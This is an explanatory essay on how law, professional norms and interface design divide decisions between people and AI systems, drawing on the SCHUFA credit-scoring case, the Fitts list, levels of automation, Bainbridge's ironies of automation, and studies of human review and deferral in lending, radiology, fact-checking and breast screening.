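# How law, professional norms and interface design divide decisions between people and AI systems

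## What is divided, and the three ways of dividing it

When a machine can do part of a job, somebody has to settle which decisions it makes and which a person makes, which of them can overrule the other, and who is responsible for the result. Engineers use the word "allocation" for assigning a task or decision to a person, a machine or both. They have studied allocation since the early 1950s, at first for air traffic control, and it now comes up wherever software scores borrowers, reads medical scans, steers cars or sends messages on somebody's behalf. Law, professional norms and interface design determine most allocations. The interface is the screens, buttons and alarms through which a person and a machine work together.

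### The parts of a loan refusal

SCHUFA, a private German company that supplies information on consumers' creditworthiness, reported unfavourably on a woman named in court papers only as OQ, and a lender then turned down her loan application. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), and *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes who did what.

The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) lists four kinds of work that a system can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. All four occur in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA gathered facts about OQ and analysed them with a statistical procedure, which placed her in a group of people with comparable characteristics and used that group's behaviour to predict how likely she was to repay, expressed as a score. The lender then decided to refuse her and acted on that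 decision by withholding the money.

After the action, somebody may still check the decision, and somebody has to answer for it. OQ tried to make both happen. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, lost in June 2020, and went to court. The CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after the complaint.

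Any of these parts can go to a person or a machine, and the choice for one does not determine the others. A clerk can collect the payslips and leave the analysis to a model. Software can flag refusals that look odd beside similar cases, and a person can check them. Answering for the result can be only partly automated, because a program can write the letter of explanation but a fine or a claim for damages falls on a company or a person.

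It is also easy to misdescribe an allocation. The lender formally made the decision, but the German court that referred the case found that banks almost always refuse when the score is insufficient, so most of the decision had been made before the lender received the score. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself a decision in the legal sense when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

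### Ability, authority and responsibility

Arguments about who should do what tend to treat three questions as one: who is able to do the task, who has final authority over it, and who is responsible afterwards.

Ability means having the skill, information and time that a task needs, so an expert who hasn't seen the case file is not able to judge the case. Authority is permission that a rule or a designer grants in advance. Final authority is the power to decide what happens when person and machine disagree. Responsibility is the duty to explain the outcome, repair it or take the blame. Contracts and statutes assign responsibility beforehand, but people mostly argue about it after something has gone wrong.

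In OQ's case, ability, authority and responsibility were separated. SCHUFA had the data and the formula, so it was able to explain her low score. The lender had the authority to grant the loan anyway. Neither clearly had responsibility for explaining the refusal. SCHUFA pointed to its clients, but the CJEU observed that a client in that position generally does not have the information needed to give an explanation. The court treated the score as a decision partly to close this gap, since the legal duty to explain then falls on the company that can explain.

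Confusing these questions leads to two bad inferences. The first is that a machine should have the last word because it is more accurate. Engineers have compared what people and machines are good at since the Fitts list of 1951, but such comparisons cannot by themselves establish who should have the last word. Hornbæk and colleagues note that the usual strategies for allocating work (automate everything possible, give each function to whichever party does it better, or minimise cost) may all leave a person without final control, which they call the authority problem.

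Inagaki and Sheridan, two engineers who work on human-machine systems, dispute the common principle that "the human must have final authority over the automation." They argue that whether it is correct depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited and because authority is tied to responsibility. When a danger leaves a person too little time to react, the right to decide is of little use to them.

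The other bad inference is from authority to responsibility, that a person who approved a decision is therefore to blame for it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), an analysis of the ways a person can take part in a computation, finds that such arrangements are prone to failures often outside the person's control, and it warns lawmakers against making scapegoats of the people involved. For example, a bank clerk who must sign each refusal but sees only the score has formal authority and carries the blame, but lacks the means to tell a sound refusal from a mistaken one.

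Many arrangements of this kind fail a rough test, which is that nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. The clerk's role fails both parts. The designer can fix this either by giving the clerk the file and the time to read it, or by moving the responsibility to whoever chose the scoring system.

### The three instruments

Law can forbid an allocation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. A lender may therefore refuse a loan fully automatically only under one of three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary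 for the contract, a statute with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. The wording may change. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 on amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws.

Law also affects this division indirectly, for example through liability. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) sorts legal rules by whether they require, encourage, discourage or prohibit human involvement in an algorithmic decision, and it puts liability rules under both "encouraging" and "discouraging". A hospital that fears being sued over an unsupervised machine will add a doctor, but it may prefer to leave the doctor out if it fears being sued when one departs from the machine's advice.

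A professional norm can require a signature. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, mention clinicians who let AI prepare a first reading of a scan and draft the report, which a person then reviews and signs off. The signature puts a name on the report, so the surgeon who relies on it knows whom to call. Such norms come from professional bodies, employers and habit, and the penalty for ignoring them can range from a colleague's disapproval to the loss of a licence.

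An interface divides the work by what it makes easy. Engineers describe this division with levels of automation, a scale of how much of a task the machine does and how much is left to the person. In the ten-level version that Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce, the person does everything at level 1 and the computer ignores the person at level 10. At level 5 the computer carries out an action only if the person approves it, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. Suppose the computer proposes refusing a loan while the loan officer is away from the desk for an hour, longer than the veto period. The refusal waits for approval at level 5 but goes out at level 6. The officer has the same knowledge and formal authority in both cases, so the designer's choice of default settles the outcome. Smaller design choices can also favour one outcome, such as letting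 the Enter key press "approve" while "reject" opens a form with six compulsory fields.

Unlike a statute or a professional code, an interface can have its effect without anyone having to obey it, so it can defeat a law without anyone intending it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can obtain a clear explanation, express their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

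Suppose the reviewer's screen shows the applicant's name, the score and two buttons, with "confirm refusal" already selected. The bank expects 200 reviews in a seven-hour day, or about two minutes for each. The applicant's letter explaining that the unpaid debt was someone else's is in another system, which needs a separate password. Every applicant who asks for a review gets one, but even a conscientious reviewer could miss every mistake for a week. A different screen and a smaller quota would help this reviewer much more than better drafting of the right to a review.

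The influence also runs in other directions. If a profession expects its members to write down their reasons, software designers have cause to provide space for them, and a statute can prescribe what a screen must show. Understanding how a decision is divided in practice therefore requires looking at law, professional norms and interface design together.

### Words for the person's place

"Human in the loop" here means that the machine's output takes effect only after a person approves it. Level 5 on the scale is an example, and so is an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs) that must ask before it sends an email. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which would include a person who only advises.

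With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. By 2016, according to a study that Crootof and colleagues cite, more than thirty states had air and missile defence systems with automatic modes under human supervision. The veto period at level 6 also puts a human on the loop, because the action goes ahead unless the person stops it.

In human review, a person examines a machine's output or decision before or after it takes effect. A radiologist reviews a draft report before signing it, and a bank employee reviews a loan refusal after the applicant complains. The timing matters to the person affected, because the loan applicant goes without the money until the review is over.

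An override is an action by which a person or a machine cancels or replaces the other's decision. A loan officer overrides the score by lending to someone it would exclude. A machine can also override a person, as in some aircraft, where a system takes control to avoid hitting the ground if the pilot fails to act. A handover is a transfer of control between a person and a machine, as when a partly automated car approaches a stretch of road it cannot handle and the driver has to take the wheel. An override settles a disagreement, but a handover can go badly without one, for example because the driver was looking elsewhere.

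Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing, without adequate checking. For example, a clerk might confirm a low score without noticing that the file mixes up two people with the same name. A radiologist might look less hard at the parts of a scan that the software has not marked. This second form of the bias is harder to notice because there was nothing on the screen to question.

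Skill decay is the loss of an ability that a person no longer practises because a machine does the work. After ten years of confirming scores, a loan officer may no longer be able to judge a shopkeeper's accounts unaided. The officer would then have the same authority but less ability to exercise it, so an arrangement that passed the test when the bank introduced it can fail later even if the rules stay the same.

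### What a division is for

Whether a division is good depends on what it is supposed to achieve. The most common purposes are accuracy, safety, speed, cost, accountability, dignity and employment.

Speed and cost usually favour the machine. The others are common reasons for keeping a person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a person can play in an algorithmic decision, and several closely match this list. A person in a corrective role improves accuracy by catching errors, fitting a general recommendation to an unusual case or counteracting bias. A person in a resilience role is there for safety, to take over or stop the system when it fails. In other roles, the person carries accountability or protects the dignity of the people affected. A "warm body" role preserves somebody's job. A person in a friction role slows the process down, which a legislator may have intended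 even if an engineer sees the delay as waste.

The allocation of tasks between people and AI affects what the remaining work is like, as well as the number of jobs. Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 workplace tasks that they knew well. The tasks more exposed to AI, meaning those that present or near-term systems could plausibly perform or greatly speed up, scored higher on novelty, creativity, happiness and freedom. The study estimated exposure from patents and did not observe employers handing tasks over to AI, so it shows only a risk that workers will lose these tasks. An employer who automates whatever AI does fastest could take away the parts of the job that workers like.

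The purposes call for different people with different powers. An employee who listens patiently to refused applicants but cannot change any decision does not make decisions more accurate. The employee may do something for the applicants' dignity, though probably less once they learn that the employee cannot change the outcome.

In lending, speed and dignity conflict directly. An online lender can answer an application in seconds if no person handles it, and many applicants want that. An applicant whom the system refuses may want somebody to hear her out, which takes an employee's time and would make everybody wait if it had to happen before every decision. The European Union's credit directive lets the system decide first and brings in a person when the applicant asks. Most people still get a quick answer. The burden falls on those wrongly refused, who must know of the right, use it and wait.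 The directive therefore also requires the lender to tell a rejected applicant, where the assessment was automated, that she can have a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

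## Deciding which parts of the work go to the machine

The credit directive settles one division of work by law, but most divisions have no such rule, so a designer has to choose. The oldest method, from 1951, compares what people and machines are good at. Later methods set a degree of automation for each stage of a task or move tasks between people and machines as the work goes on. None has become a formula, and Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, judged that more than sixty years of attention had brought little progress.

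### The Fitts list

Ten psychologists wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for a US government board that was planning the future air traffic control system and wanted to know what research on human abilities it needed. They described four possible systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one monitored by people, one in which people performed certain critical functions and semi-automatic machinery did the rest, and one in which people kept control with the help of better displays and computers. To help choose among such systems, they drew up eleven statements about whether people or machines were better at particular tasks.

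| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
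| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Concrete cases support several of the entries. The eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. When researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air and then let them see their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin leveling the aircraft, much longer than an autopilot would have taken.

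Read literally, the list means that planners should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, but its authors qualified it. They compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future." They also wanted planners to consider training, maintenance and the loss of skills that people rarely use.

Fitts and his co-authors gave their firmest advice about monitoring. They considered it one of the worst kinds of work for keeping people alert, because people who watch a machine while little happens get bored and sometimes fall asleep. They proposed instead that people do the active work and machines check them, for example by preventing them from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

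### Entries that have changed sides

The warning about future machines has come true for much of the left-hand column. In 1951 nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, or work out a general rule from many particular cases. Machine learning now does this routinely, and SCHUFA's credit score is a modest example.

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reports that, under some conditions, computers could already beat people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering general knowledge questions. These tasks depend on perception and recall, which the Fitts list treated as human strengths. The list also treated flexibility as a human strength, but *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a review of 123 sources written with new nuclear plants in mind, describes AI and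 adaptive systems as flexible in ways that early designers did not envisage. It adds that in some cases these systems match or exceed people at tasks once considered uniquely human.

According to the 2025 review, many frameworks still leave decisions to a person on the grounds that machines cannot yet develop judgment and expertise. This is weak evidence about AI in 2026, because the review tested no systems and collects literature going back to 1983, much of it advice. An office that wants to know whether a model can judge disputed claims will have to test it on such claims.

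The right-hand column has also become less dependable because it treats machines as a single category, which was reasonable in 1951 but works poorly now. A conventional program always gives the same answer to the same file, but a language model may not, so speed at routine work no longer guarantees uniformity.

### Three objections to the list

Practitioners kept using the list anyway. In 1997, more than thirty years after critics began attacking it, the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique, according to a review cited by De Winter and Dodou.

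Jordan argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines always ends by removing the person. The comparison requires describing human work in a machine's terms, such as speed, force and error rate. Once engineers have that description, they can build something that scores better on it, and the person "can be replaced by a machine", in the words quoted by de Winter and Dodou. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, similarly complains that human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them.

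De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. That reply was more convincing in 1951, when a programmer had to specify a task exactly before a machine could do it. Machine learning works from examples, so a machine can now acquire an ability that nobody can describe. On ability alone, then, Jordan's prediction looks stronger than it did. But "always" goes too far, because ability is only one reason to include a person. Dignity and accountability are others, and a comparison of error rates doesn't measure them.

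Price raised a more practical objection in 1985. Allocation methods assume that a designer has enough data to predict how people will perform under the specific conditions of a new system. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," Price wrote. In a 1983 report for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Price and coauthors had already called allocation "an intractable problem" that gets worse as systems become more complex. More than 65 years after the list appeared, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the data were still largely missing.

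The objection is strongest where the events that matter are rare, since nobody can observe thousands of reactor emergencies. A benefits office has more to observe because its staff handle the same kinds of claim all day. It can record how long each claim takes and how many refusals are reversed on appeal. But those figures only describe how staff perform without the new software, so the office has to run a trial to learn how they perform with it.

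*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) argues that designers should ask how to make people and machines get along, rather than who does what. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Dekker and Woods reject the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work. They argue that automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines".

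They are right about the effects. A caseworker who no longer adds up payslips also stops noticing the odd ones, which nobody had listed as a task. But somebody still has to decide whether the caseworker or the software adds up the payslips. De Winter and Dodou complain, with some justification, that theories of human-machine teamwork leave this question open and are hard to test.

In "Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation", de Winter and Dodou defend the list, which was written to guide designers, as a scientific theory that explains allocations people have already made. They judge it by six criteria: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability. They argue that it meets them because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that engineers automate a function when the machine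 surpasses the person and otherwise do not. This is hard to fault as a description of aircraft, robots and cars up to 2011. It is less help to a designer, because engineers may usually automate what machines do best without being wise to do so. Fitts said in 1962 that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

### A level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single choice between person and machine with four choices, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For each stage, the designer picks a level from fully manual to fully automatic. A program for reading scans might be highly automated for analysis but not for decisions, while an airbag is automatic at every stage.

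The designer then asks how this profile would affect the workload and skills of the people in the system, their awareness of what is going on, and their tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision only after this. This order is the main departure from the Fitts list, which assigns tasks based on the machine's performance without examining the work left to people.

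Levels can change as the work goes on. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a 1979 experiment in which a computer took over decisions when the operator was controlling by hand and had one other task waiting, or when an autopilot was in control and three were waiting. The 2025 review includes an assembly system that gives a robot more of the work when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and returns the work when the partner recovers. These arrangements also burden the person, who must always know which tasks the computer currently has.

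Most papers in that review recommend moderate automation, where the machine waits for approval or allows time for a veto. But an office needs to know how this would affect its own staff, which a count of recommendations doesn't show.

### Predicting what more automation will do

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled the results of 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it did more of the work or took over a later stage of it. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But people using more automated systems performed worse when the automation failed, and they were less aware of the situation. These harms seemed most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

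Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies of nuclear plant operators, doubt that this evidence supports a simple rule for designers outside the laboratory: where failures would be serious, let the machine analyse and let a person choose. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators. Across the five studies, more automation went with better routine performance in one, worse performance in another, and no change in the other three. In their own study, the operators' awareness rose as the plant's procedures became more automated, the opposite of the predicted effect.

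They add that several airlines abandoned policies that ranked cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy. When a speaker at a 2014 workshop on oil drilling asked whether anybody found levels of automation useful, nobody said yes.

Five studies are too few to refute the pattern. Its most important part, the prediction that skilled workers will cope worse with failures after heavy automation, is largely untested. Only one of the five studies measured how well people took over when they had to work manually again, and it found no relation with the degree of automation. The prediction is a good reason to rehearse failures before introducing a system, though not a reliable guide to how well people will cope.

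### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why failures might go badly. Her paper is about industrial plants whose operators must take over in abnormal conditions, and she reasons from examples and earlier studies.

The division of work starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to automate the operator away. But designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. Nobody selected these tasks to form a sensible job, and they usually consist of watching the system and taking over when it fails.

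Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long period of only monitoring the process, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator would. A takeover also usually happens because something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than routine operation.

Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Researchers have since measured skill loss among doctors who work with AI. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a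 feel for it, but someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Monitoring a machine is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source of information where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

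Bainbridge's most serious point is that an operator who must check the computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to confirm that the computer is deciding well. The operator cannot follow the calculations at the computer's speed and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgment was inadequate, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either.

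She suggested several remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of hiding a developing fault. If a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

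Some of Bainbridge's concerns about automation apply less to offices. She observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a caseworker can put a file aside and return to it later. Her concerns about knowledge fading with disuse and about people having to check a machine that is supposed to know better apply to offices almost unchanged.

### Writing down the job that remains

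Her argument suggests testing any allocation by writing down the job that remains for the person and asking whether anyone could do it. The description should cover what the person sees, how much time they have, how often something goes wrong, how they could tell, and where they get practice.

An imaginary city office decides 400 housing benefit claims a day. At the first stage, software reads the forms, payslips and leases and fetches earnings from the tax register. A clerk handles whatever the software cannot read, which is possible only if the software flags doubtful documents. If it reads a blurred 3 as an 8 and doesn't flag the document, the clerk will never see the mistake.

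The analysis contains two tasks. Software should add up a household's income and compare it with the legal limit, because that is deduction. Predicting which claimants are dishonest is induction from past cases, and a caseworker who receives only a risk score cannot check the prediction. The office could drop the score and have the software point out specific conflicts that a caseworker can look into, such as a lease and a payslip with different addresses.

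The cheapest proposal for the decision itself is to have software grant or refuse every claim while one supervisor watches and intervenes. Nobody could do the supervisor's job, which would be to look at about one decision a minute for seven hours and stop the few that are wrong. Alternatively, the software could grant the clear cases and prepare the refusals, about 60 a day, which would take effect only when a caseworker approved them. Three caseworkers would each have 20 refusals a day and 21 minutes for each one, enough to read the file and telephone the claimant.

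Once a claim is decided, software can pay the money and send the letters. Each letter should name an employee who can reopen the claim and correct the payment if there was a mistake.

This arrangement passes the test on its first day but may fail it in the third year, because by then some caseworkers will have seen only refusals that software prepared and will never have worked through a claim from the beginning. Adding a fourth caseworker would help. The four could take turns, with one of them each day deciding ten random claims from scratch, at 42 minutes a claim, with the software's answer hidden.

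The sample would also cover grants, which nobody else examines. If the software wrongly granted 2% of all claims, or eight a day, the sample would include about one of them a week. Evidence would build up slowly, but it would give the office the kind of figures Price found missing, on how people and software decide the same claims. The sample takes a quarter of the caseworkers' time, and a manager who bought the software to save that time will be tempted to cut the sample first.

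## Estimating whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone

The benefits office requires caseworkers to approve every refusal its software prepares, assuming they will catch the software's mistakes. But they will also overturn some correct refusals. Whether the review improves the decisions depends on how often each happens.

### Corrected errors and spoiled answers

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and a person reviews every answer. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right, and changing a right one always makes it wrong. The final answer is therefore right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*)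 of cases, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer changed it, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)*d*. The accuracy of the two together is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 3% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the machine gets 950 right and 50 wrong. On average, the reviewer corrects 20 and spoils 28.5, so the combined accuracy is 94.15%, which is worse than the machine alone. The reviewer leaves 97% of the right answers untouched but still lowers accuracy because the machine gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

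Review breaks even when the reviewer spoils as many answers as they correct, or when *f* = *d*(1 − *a*)/*a*, which is 2.1% in this example. If the machine's accuracy rises to 99% and the reviewer still corrects 40% of its errors, the limit falls to 0.4%, or about one right answer in 250. *d* may fall as well, because the errors a better machine still makes may be harder for a person to spot. Both *d* and *f* depend partly on the design of the screen, so neither is a fixed trait of the reviewer.

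These shares are hard to measure when the machine makes few errors. At 99% accuracy, 1,000 test cases contain only about ten machine errors. If the reviewer corrects four of them, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 12% to 74%. A test large enough to measure the machine's accuracy well can therefore be much too small to show whether review helps. The office also needs a source of right answers other than the reviewer.

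Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose that each error the reviewer corrects would have cost ten times as much as each answer they spoil. In the first example, the corrections then save 200 units and the spoiled answers cost 28.5, so the review is worthwhile if the reviewer's time costs less than the difference. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review would break even if the reviewer spoiled 21% of the right answers.

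In cancer screening, a missed tumour can be fatal, while a false alarm means further tests and some anxious days. Accuracy is also a poor guide because so few of the women screened have cancer. If six in 1,000 do, a program that classified them all as healthy would be 99.4% accurate.

### Two surveys of the experiments

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the machine helps the person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied both tests to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To pool results measured in different ways, they used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided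 by the spread of individual scores.

People with AI beat people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, there was a gain of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

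Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns, using the same interface for two tasks and an AI that was 73% accurate at each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they corrected. People classifying pictures of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, so for every 100 pictures they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

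Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35.

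The old pattern has therefore persisted despite a large change in the technology. The size of the shortfall is less certain, because it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The survey also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the models now in use, and people checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 survey had fixed such a division in advance. The 2026 result is a correlation, and other features of those experiments may explain it. Still, it is a reason to study how people and AI are combined rather than whether they work well together in general.

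### Advice to expert readers

In most of the experiments, the machine gave an answer and a person decided. A machine can also sort cases so that some get more human attention than others, or it can decide most cases and leave the uncertain ones to a person.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The AI, which dates from 2019, used only the image. The researchers scored everyone against the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

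The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Its advice narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate. The clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

On average, the gains and losses cancelled out. Advice helped when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. The harm is odd because someone who weighs evidence correctly can disregard a weak hint. Agarwal and colleagues attribute it to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own reading, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the estimate as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image.

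Suppose a radiologist suspects an infection because of a faint shadow, and an AI puts the probability of infection at 40% because of the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence and becomes more confident, the shadow has been counted twice. In the researchers' model, this double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, while giving the advice too little weight only makes it less useful.

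They calculate that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without the AI's advice. Better training might change this, since an ideal combination of the two sources would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring also suggested training the AI on information that the person is not already using.

Another approach is to pool separate judgments, so that nobody has to decide how far to trust the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made different errors. However, the cases were written descriptions, and pooling several opinions on every real patient would be expensive.

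### Deferring the uncertain cases

A deferral rule gives each case to either the machine or a person. The machine must report a calibrated confidence level, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90%. The machine decides a case unless a person would be right more often on cases of that kind.

Suppose the benefits office tests its software and its caseworkers separately on a day's 400 claims and gets these results:

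| Software's confidence | Claims | Software right | Caseworkers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 297 | 285 |
| 90% | 80 | 72 | 68 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All claims | 400 | 381 | 369 |

The caseworkers are worse overall, but they are better on the 20 claims where the software's confidence is lowest. If the software defers those 20 to them and decides the rest, the office gets 385 claims right, more than either would get alone. If it also defers the 80 claims in the middle group, the total falls back to 381. The 20 deferred claims would fill one caseworker's day.

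In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried giving people the cases where an AI was least confident. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by another AI were factually accurate. The judging AI, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the judging AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict.

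This is clear complementarity, even though the people were much worse than the machine overall. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked about best on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. When they repeated the test with people who had more practice, deferral still helped (90.3%), but showing them the evidence no longer did.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to find the best threshold. The researchers measured how often people classified statements correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. People did better than the AI when the estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more extreme. The best rule was therefore to have people classify the statements in that range and the AI classify the rest.

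They tested the rule on 2,000 new participants in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deferral was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who saw the AI's estimates and judged every statement themselves. Hiding the estimates from people on the deferred statements made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all the gain came from dividing the statements well rather than from the advice.

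In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues redid the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, with web access. The model alone was 86.4% accurate. People who saw its estimates and made every decision themselves would be 83.0% accurate, 3.4 points lower. The best deferral rule, which would send 13.9% of statements to people, would reach 86.7%, only 0.3 points above the model alone.

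These figures for people are projections that assume people would respond to the new model's estimates as participants did to GPT-4o's in 2024. Those participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might add more. On the other hand, the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The model is probably better than its score, so people would have even less to correct.

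### Sorting and checking in breast screening

The best evidence from actual work comes from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the Swedish MASAI trial, software sent each mammogram to either one radiologist or two and helped them detect suspicious findings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading.

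Early results for AI-supported mammography showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The number of interval cancers is a better test of benefit than the number detected, because some detected cancers would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that came to light before the next round or within two years of the last one.

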